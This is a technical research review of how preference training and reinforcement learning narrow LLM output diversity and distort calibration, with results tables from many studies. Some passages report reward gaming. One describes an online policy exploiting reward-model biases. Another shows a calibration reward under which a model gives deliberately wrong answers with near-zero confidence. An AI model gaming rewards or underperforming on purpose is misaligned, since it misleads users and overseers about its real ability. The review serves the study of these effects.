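In the invented-people test, DPO produced much less varied outputs when trained on fresh pairs from the current policy than when trained on fixed pairs, scoring 8.5 against 20.4. This counts against the view that fixed pairs are the main cause of narrowing, because fresh pairs should then have helped. The two versions shared a starting model, loss and reward, which makes this one of the closest comparisons available, although it used only one prompt. The likely reason for the result is a feedback loop in which the policy's less varied responses become its training data.

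Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that better sampling can have this effect even with exact knowledge of people's preferences. Under IPO, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta},$$

where $w(y)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and prefer either one to C 95 percent of the time. If the three are equally common in the data, A's average win rate is 0.067 higher than B's. At $\beta=0.02$ and with a neutral reference model, the optimal policy favours A over B by 28 to 1. If an improved policy supplies the data and writes C only 10 percent of the time, with A and B equally common, the gap grows to 0.09 and the odds to 90 to 1.

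Chen, He and colleagues prove that when a policy repeatedly supplies its own training data and reference model, some settings make it either lose nearly all its entropy or oscillate between responses, while others keep it stable. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

Online training can still produce better responses. In *Bridging*, Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO won 83.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and offline DPO won 53.2 percent. However, *CroCo* (2026) found that offline DPO did better on Danish-language tasks, and attributes this to the online policy exploiting biases in the reward model. In the *Bridging* experiments on mathematics, entropy fell sharply with both online DPO and GRPO, although their gradient estimates are very different. The experiments could not show whether offline DPO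 also reduced entropy, because the measurement used responses from the starting model.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared published models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. On open-ended programming tasks, the reinforcement-learning models wrote code with less varied wording and structure than the DPO models, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many working programs with distinct behavior they produced. Several of the reinforcement-learning models had already been trained with DPO, so the comparison partly measures the effect of extra training.

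The strongest evidence against fixed pairs comes from a summarization experiment in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. The table gives the average embedding distance between the summaries. KTO learns from responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one loss. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the average distance was 0.46 on the human data.

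| Method | Human-labelled pairs | Pairs with a larger model's summary as the winner |
|---|---|---|
| KTO (offline) | 0.41 | 0.07–0.08 |
| ORPO (offline) | 0.32 | 0.07–0.08 |
| DPO (offline) | 0.24 | 0.07–0.08 |
| GRPO (online) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| PPO (online) | 0.21 | 0.22 |

With human-labelled pairs, online training had no consistent advantage, and PPO was the least diverse method. When a larger model wrote every winning summary, diversity nearly vanished under the offline methods, while GRPO and PPO kept much more. The online methods also learned from those pairs, but through a reward model that scored the policy's own summaries.

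The offline models reproduced the larger model's writing patterns. About 10 percent of the DPO model's summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5 percent of the larger model's summaries. The rate was about 0.2 percent both in human summaries and in summaries from the model trained on human-labelled pairs. Fixed pairs therefore did the most harm here when all the preferred responses came from one narrow source.

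## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage

The summarization experiment suggests that the training data is a cause of lost diversity. To find out where a chat model loses diversity, researchers have to measure its diversity after every training stage.

Early studies compared fewer stages. Shypula and colleagues describe one from 2023, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, in which 7-billion-parameter models learned to summarize text. PPO reduced variety in both wording and meaning compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. The same year, Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with help from an RLHF-trained model were less varied than those written with help from a base model. These results drew attention to preference training, but a comparison that starts from a fine-tuned model cannot show how much diversity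 the fine-tuning had already removed.

### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at every training stage of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training that share a base model.

The Think line learns to reason step by step before answering. Its fine-tuning data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models. The Instruct line answers directly, and its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models start reinforcement learning from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO.

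Each checkpoint generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics to creative writing and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared the final answers. The average embedding distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

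| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The 38 percent loss in the Instruct line is a net figure. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity, and the further training on broader data raised diversity from 38 to 62 percent of the base level. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore raise diversity as well as lower it.

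In the Instruct line, DPO reduced diversity most on tasks where fine-tuning had reduced it least. On CRUXEval, where models predict the output of a short program, fine-tuning removed 9 percent of diversity and DPO removed 63 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the figures were 8 and 48 percent. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fine-tuning removed 73 percent and DPO removed 4 percent. The Think line had little diversity left before DPO, and DPO slightly increased it on three mathematics and code tasks.

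Reinforcement learning hardly changed average diversity in either line, although on GSM8K it removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line. Both lines used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Reward baselines, group normalization and ratio clipping are used only during reinforcement learning, so they cannot have caused the earlier loss of 61 to 66 percent.

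The 93 percent for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks, because most of these models did not improve much, and a policy that has barely changed will keep its diversity whatever the training method. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61 percent, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. In creative writing, a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

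The RL-Zero model trained on checkable instructions, such as a required format or length, was the one clearer success. Its accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 45 to 60 percent, and the embedding distance among its correct responses rose from 0.33 to 0.37.

### The evidence for training data as a cause

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct to the data. Two teachers with related training produce similar answers, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow distribution. The earlier summarization experiment supports this explanation because it kept the method fixed and changed who wrote the preferred summaries.

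The Olmo comparison is observational, however. Think and Instruct differ in their starting points, the number and kind of sources, whether the training text includes reasoning, and their preference pairs. The models are also all from one family and the same size. A controlled test would start from one checkpoint and change only the number of teachers.

The two lines ended with similar diversity, at 38 and 34 percent, even though their datasets were very different. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but perhaps not where it ends up. The endpoints could also be similar because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model's parameters and both lines drew their DPO prompts from the same pool.

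Karouzos and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that writing out the reasoning narrows the final answer. They made the Think models skip their reasoning and report that this recovered no diversity. Their figures support this on most tasks, but not on summarization. Without reasoning, embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse. On one of the news sets, a language-model judge preferred 98 percent of the summaries to the reference when the models reasoned, but only 50 percent when they didn't.

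### The same stages in Llama models

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with several further-trained versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. In one task, a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place, and a program that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. The share of rounds the program won measures how concentrated the model's choices were, because it equals the average probability of the most likely hiding place. If the model chose evenly among seven places, the program would win 14 percent of the time.

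| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33% | 25% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 47% |
| After DPO as well | 75% | 65% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 78% | 67% |

The trained models in the table come from *Tulu 3*, whose training ends with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Fine-tuning and DPO both made the model much more predictable, and reinforcement learning added only two or three points. In rock-paper-scissors, fine-tuning changed the equivalent figure little, DPO raised it by about seven points at both model sizes, and reinforcement learning added no more than about three.

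In both this family and Olmo, most of the narrowing came before the stage that uses sampled rewards. But that stage started from models that DPO had already narrowed, so the results give little idea of what the same reinforcement learning would do to a more varied policy.

Some of the bias was present before any of this training. When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models answered 7 most often, but only by a small margin. The trained models gave 7 far more often, and Meta's own trained version gave it most of the time.

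### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Some loss of diversity is desirable. A model that makes ten different mistakes on a mathematics problem has more varied output than one that always answers correctly. To separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all responses and among correct responses only, on tasks with checkable answers. If the loss came entirely from removing mistakes, the distance among correct responses would stay the same.

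The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in diversity among correct responses by the fall among all responses. MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the loss that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
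| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the lost diversity came from correct responses becoming less varied. In the finished Think model, this narrowing accounts for 65 to 95 percent of the loss on the same five tasks. Karouzos and colleagues put the share for MBPP at 38 percent in their text, but their table implies 62 to 65 percent, so they may have swapped the two parts of the loss.

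The shares are approximate because the second measurement covers only problems with at least two correct responses. The base model solves fewer problems, so its average covers a different and probably easier set. HumanEval is the least certain case because the paper gives the base model's accuracy there as 1.6 percent in one table and 18 percent in another.

Narrowing reduces the benefit of combining several answers. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared two models with about 49 percent accuracy in algebra. Taking the most common answer added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied, and 7 points for the Think model without its reasoning.

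This method cannot separate good losses from bad ones in creative writing or on contested questions, because they have no answer key. Both finished models kept 37 percent of the base model's diversity in creative writing and 22 percent on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and other contested topics. A language-model judge preferred their responses to the base model's in 97 percent of the story comparisons and 91 to 94 percent of the PRISM comparisons. The judge compared one response from each model at a time, so it could not penalize a model for giving everyone the same good answer.

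Shypula and colleagues measured quality and diversity together, as the number of distinct good programs divided by the number of programs sampled. They wrote 108 tasks that each described an input but left the program's purpose open, and drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program counted as good if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input.

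This measure can rise even as good outputs become more repetitive. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 8 that work, all different, and the second writes 28 that work, of which 14 are different. The first scores 0.25 (8/32) and the second 0.44 (14/32), although half of the second model's working programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models scored higher overall than base and fine-tuned models, but produced more duplicates among their working programs than the fine-tuned models did.

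The metric for stories multiplies the difference between two responses by the quality score of each. Preference-trained models again scored higher, but the result depends heavily on the quality scale. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the product grows by a factor of about 2.6, so the score can rise even if variety halves. Such a model may still be the better choice for a user who will read several drafts and pick one. The unweighted figure, which fell, is more informative for someone who wants to know which kinds of story the model has stopped writing.

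### Similarity between finished models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the answers of finished models are. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79 percent of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

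These figures measure how similar finished models are, but not how much variety training removed, because the main comparison has no base models. Jiang and colleagues do not determine why the models are similar, but mention shared data and contamination with other models' outputs as possible causes.

The similarity scale is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated responses as a reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

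In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even under a sampling method designed to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity reflects repeated ideas. Much of the rest comes from answering the same request.

A smaller dispute concerns the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original responses and found that 90 percent used a river and only 3 percent used weaving. In another 750 responses from 15 newer models, 81 percent used a river. The answers are highly concentrated on one image rather than two, with a long tail of rarer images.

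Neither team has a human baseline. People might also choose the river very often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Annotators' preference for typical text

A familiar image might become even more common partly because annotators prefer familiar text. "Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" calls this preference typicality bias and treats it as a cause of mode collapse. The bias would be in the preference data, so even a perfect optimizer would reproduce it.

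A simple model shows how a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose the reward is a response's true quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

When responses are equally good, the exponent widens the gap between their probabilities under the reference model. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 60 and 40 percent to two equally good responses. With $\alpha=0.5$, annotators would choose the more typical one only 55 percent of the time. But at $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6, and the optimal policy would produce that response 92 percent of the time. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60–40.

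Some evidence about annotators' tastes comes from West and Potts, who had people compare four-line poems by a 70-billion-parameter base model and two trained versions, in separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. People judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics and never the most pleasant. Overall preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

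This result fits typicality bias but doesn't establish it. A correlation of −0.08 means annotators gave almost no credit for originality, not that they penalized it. The study also had only 15 poems per topic and did not measure each poem's probability under the base model. A stronger test would compare equally good responses that differ in that probability.

Prompting can bring back some variety without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. When asked to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one model's response embeddings varied in about 29 directions, up from about 17. Among responses that a language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically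 significant.

These results weaken Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at inference time cannot solve the problem, since the only such change they tested was removing reasoning. But most users will not write an unusual prompt, and doing so may also lower quality, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure.

### Wording, meaning and strategy

The size of the loss depends on how diversity is measured, and sometimes one measure rises while another falls. On PRISM, the Think model's word variety rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while its embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09, the same pattern as in creative writing. Counting only word sequences would therefore make the model look more diverse after training. Part of the rise in word variety may come from the base model's tendency to repeat itself within a response. On GSM8K, by contrast, both measures fell.

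Karouzos and colleagues also scored responses with a classifier that judges whether one response supports or contradicts another. A score above 1 means more contradiction than agreement. On PRISM, the score fell from 1.09 to 1.04 in the Think line and to 0.95 in the Instruct line. Two models with equally low embedding distance can therefore differ in how often their own responses contradict each other. The score does not show whether these contradictions reflect a range of views or inconsistency, and they might reflect either.

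Measuring how evenly a model uses numbers can overstate its randomness. When West and Potts asked for sequences of ten random numbers, the trained 70-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* models used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeated numbers, as the base model's did, while the trained models' sequences most often contained none.

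In mathematics, users may care less about wording than about whether a model can solve a problem in several ways. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Word overlap and embedding distance often didn't match their judgments. Correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the problem and format the answer in similar ways. A reworded solution can also be further from the original than a solution that uses a different approach.

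Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85 percent of pairs, and using a second language model led to the same conclusions. They took 469 problems with at least three workable approaches and counted the approaches in 16 correct solutions to each, so removing wrong answers could not directly lower the count. The table shows results for two Qwen2.5 models, with the average number of approaches found in the "approaches" columns. The last three methods add a reward for diversity.

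| Training | 3B, pass@32 | 3B, approaches | 7B, pass@32 | 7B, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 2.30 | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| Reward for embedding distance | 63.9% | 1.85 | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| Reward for varied wording | 65.9% | 1.52 | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| Reward for varied equations | 66.7% | 1.88 | 71.1% | 1.57 |

With GRPO, models solved more problems in 32 attempts but used fewer approaches. Pass@k can therefore improve while a model's methods become less varied. Adding rewards for surface diversity did not reliably fix this, and in the 7-billion-parameter model, all three of these rewards led to fewer approaches than GRPO alone.

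The finding that reinforcement learning removes little diversity may understate the loss of variety in method. The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's embedding distance, but that measure is poor at detecting changes of method.

The drop under GRPO still does not show whether low gradient variance contributed. A GRPO-trained model differs from an untrained one in what the policy was rewarded for and how far it has moved, as well as in the estimator. The comparisons of Olmo, Llama and Qwen models all have this limitation, because none varies gradient variance alone. Lee and colleagues' count of approaches would be a good measure of diversity for an experiment that did.

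## What happens to calibration

A narrower model is not necessarily overconfident. If it always gives the same answer and that answer is right, its certainty is justified. The table shows results for four models on four-option questions.

| Probability the model gives its top answer | How often that answer is right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (an even split) | 25% | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.30, underconfident |
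| 100% | 70% | 0.30, overconfident |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give two examples of perfect calibration, a model that splits its probability evenly across the answers and a model that is always correct. When they trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, the error fell to near zero, but the model drifted towards random guessing, with 25 percent accuracy.

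Concentrating probability on fewer answers makes a model overconfident when the probability of those answers rises faster than their accuracy. Calibration can only be measured on questions with a right answer, so the evidence comes from factual, mathematical and programming questions. We can infer little from it about questions of taste or values.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure a model's confidence: the probabilities of the tokens it writes, the confidence it states when asked, and the agreement among several sampled answers.

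Agreement between sampled answers, stated confidence, and the token-based probability of a complete response can differ widely. Suppose a model always answers 12, with a stated confidence of 80 percent, and has 100 equally likely ways of writing the solution. Agreement is 100 percent, but each complete response has a probability of 1 percent. If training reduced the 100 wordings to one, that probability would rise to 100 percent although the answer had not changed.

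Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured two of the three kinds. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests. "Overconfidence" is the calibration error where confidence exceeds accuracy. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | Separation |
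|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell under both measures, which can happen simply because accuracy rises. Overconfidence rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so the paper's conclusion that this kind of training worsens overconfidence holds for only one of the two. Separation got worse under both. (By the paper's formula, overconfidence could never exceed the total calibration error, as it does in two rows. The researchers probably averaged it over the overconfident answers alone.)

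### Entropy and overconfidence under GRPO

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues varied entropy to see how confidence changed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. They added $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the average next-token entropy, and set $\alpha$ to −0.001 (which rewards concentration), 0, 0.001 or 0.002.

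Confidence here is the average log-probability per token, calculated separately for correct and incorrect responses. Before training, confidence was generally higher for correct responses. Ordinary GRPO raised both values and narrowed the gap between them. Overconfidence was greatest at $\alpha=-0.001$, then 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and entropy collapse followed a similar order. The variety of word sequences in the responses also tracked entropy closely during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

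The matching order is weaker evidence than it appears. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi$ over the policy's own tokens, so a policy with lower entropy has higher average log-probabilities whatever its accuracy. The gap also narrows partly because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, which leaves less room between the two groups as both approach that limit. Jin and colleagues did not report a calibration error or a separation score, which would have settled whether confidence had become less informative. The fall in separation that Ma and colleagues measured in another Qwen model suggests that it had.

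Preventing the entropy collapse did not reduce accuracy. In another run, Jin and colleagues switched on the entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its starting level of about 0.37 nats. Entropy ended at 0.31 nats, compared with 0.018 for GRPO without the bonus, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.4 percent, compared with 45.0.

They also varied the number of updates per batch and the training data. The smaller datasets each had 616 problems, chosen at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. The table gives averages over the same five tests.

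| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| All problems, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| All problems, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 616 random problems, one update | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |
| 616 similar problems, one update | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |

More updates per batch raised training rewards but improved test accuracy by less than one percentage point, and pass@64 fell. Extra updates don't always lower entropy, however. With a higher upper clipping limit, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster.

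Clustered problems, which are less varied, produced lower entropy than random ones at four of the five dataset sizes tested, but the differences were small compared with the effect of cutting the dataset to 616 problems.

Jin and colleagues did not measure calibration in the experiments on updates and data. None of these runs isolates gradient variance, because an entropy bonus changes the objective, repeated updates make the responses stale, and a smaller dataset changes what the model learns from.

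### Which training stage harms calibration

The best-known early report of calibration loss is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. According to Xiao, Hou and colleagues, it found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after RLHF was not. The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, so it cannot show which stage caused the loss.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured how each training stage affected LLaMA-7B's calibration, using token probabilities. They first fine-tuned the model on instructions with model answers, then applied PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. The fine-tuning generally harmed calibration, and three epochs of PPO caused no significant further harm.

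Their PPO result may not extend to heavier training. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA greatly reduced the harm from instruction tuning in their experiments, so it may also have protected the model during PPO.

How much instruction tuning harmed calibration depended on the data. When Zhu, Xu and colleagues used equal amounts of two datasets, Alpaca, which GPT-3 generated from 175 seed tasks, did more harm than a more varied set written by volunteers. Longer training usually made calibration worse. The effect of narrow data resembles the pattern for diversity, where imitating a narrow source removed much of the variety before reinforcement learning began.

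According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Xie and colleagues argued more recently, in 2026, that the problem arises in the later stage. They held that supervised fine-tuning tends towards calibrated confidence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO induce overconfidence by exploiting the reward. The two positions are compatible if imitating enough varied examples produces good calibration and repeated passes over a small, uniform set undo it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues' results fit that reading, but they did not test it directly.

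### Reward models that favour high confidence

Stated confidence can also rise for the simpler reason that the reward model scores it higher. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response. The test used numerical scores, so it does not show that reward models prefer confident wording in general.

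Models trained with PPO or DPO also stated high confidence more often than the fine-tuned models they started from, but the effect on calibration error was mixed. For Llama-3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered the error in nine of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two prompt styles. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, it raised the error on five of six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time. The paper's claim that PPO degrades calibration is therefore stronger than its results support.

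Leng and colleagues ran a better test of the reward model's role by asking for a confidence score during training. With the ordinary reward model, Llama-3-8B had a calibration error of 0.222 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on good responses and low ones on bad responses. With the same prompts, the error fell to 0.121 and accuracy stayed at about 77 percent. Reducing gradient noise would not remove the original reward model's preference for high confidence scores.

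Stated confidence can also be uninformative in current models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on a narrow task, judging which text an author of a given age had written. For five of them, stated confidence either was no useful guide to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so a high figure was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The study did not compare training methods.

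### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute overconfidence in token probabilities to preference collapse, in which the policy exaggerates majority preferences. They argue that the same exaggeration occurs on multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Their remedy fine-tunes a finished model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and other subjects. A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a calibration term, which groups answers by confidence and pulls each group's confidence towards its accuracy.

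The table gives results on 2,000 new questions from the same sources. Temperature scaling, the comparison method, divides the model's scores for the options by a single number chosen on separate data. This spreads out the probabilities without changing which option ranks first.

| Model | Error before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuned on answers | Second version | Accuracy: before / answers / second version |
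|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% / 64% / 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% / 45% / 60% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% / 66% / 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% / 65% / 83% |

Fine-tuning on answers gave the lowest calibration error for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. On a separate set of science questions, it clearly beat temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, roughly matched it for Llama, and did worse for Vicuna (0.033 against 0.022). The models also kept most of their performance on open-ended instructions.

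These results show that overconfidence after preference training is often reversible. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because 3,000 worked examples of a task would probably improve calibration on that task whatever had caused the overconfidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired models gave more varied responses.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach builds calibration into reinforcement learning. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward pays the same for a lucky guess as for a justified answer, and a model loses nothing by claiming certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted the Brier score:

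$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2.$$

This is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they removed some of the relevant paragraphs. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

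| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other accuracy | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers in both settings (37 and 46 percent), exactly as it would for a model that always claimed complete certainty. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because the model was right more often, and it worsened on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy barely changed. The Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and cut it to half the starting model's level on unfamiliar questions.

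*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. Models trained with the correctness-only reward were generally the most overconfident. None of the runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the normalization that Bereket and Leskovec blamed for extreme forecasts cannot be the only cause of overconfidence.

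Some calibration rewards train a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the reward is $1+\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. A model that has a 60 percent chance of being right and reports that confidence receives −0.07 on average. It would receive about 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues saw this in practice. On the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 21 percent with the correctness reward, 20 percent with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 2 percent with the reward above.

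Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy from the Brier term in Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 32.8 percent with the term and 40.0 percent with ordinary GRPO, although the gap over all five tests was only 0.9 points. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model because its confident responses are more often right, so lowering confidence by making those responses rarer also lowers accuracy. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the solution and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier term but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

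### A lower-variance calibration target

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a less noisy calibration signal helps. The noisier signal compares a response's stated confidence with whether that response was correct. The other compares it with the success rate of the group of eight responses, which has an eighth of the variance. If six of the eight are correct, the first target is 1 for those six and 0 for the other two, while the second is 0.75 for all eight. The table shows averages over the five mathematics tests.

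| Target for stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The response's own correctness | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| The group's success rate | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| A mixture of the two | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The lower-variance target alone gave the worst calibration, although it did better than the noisy target on MATH-500 (0.038 against 0.068). The mixture had the lowest average error and kept gradients steadier during training than the noisy target did.

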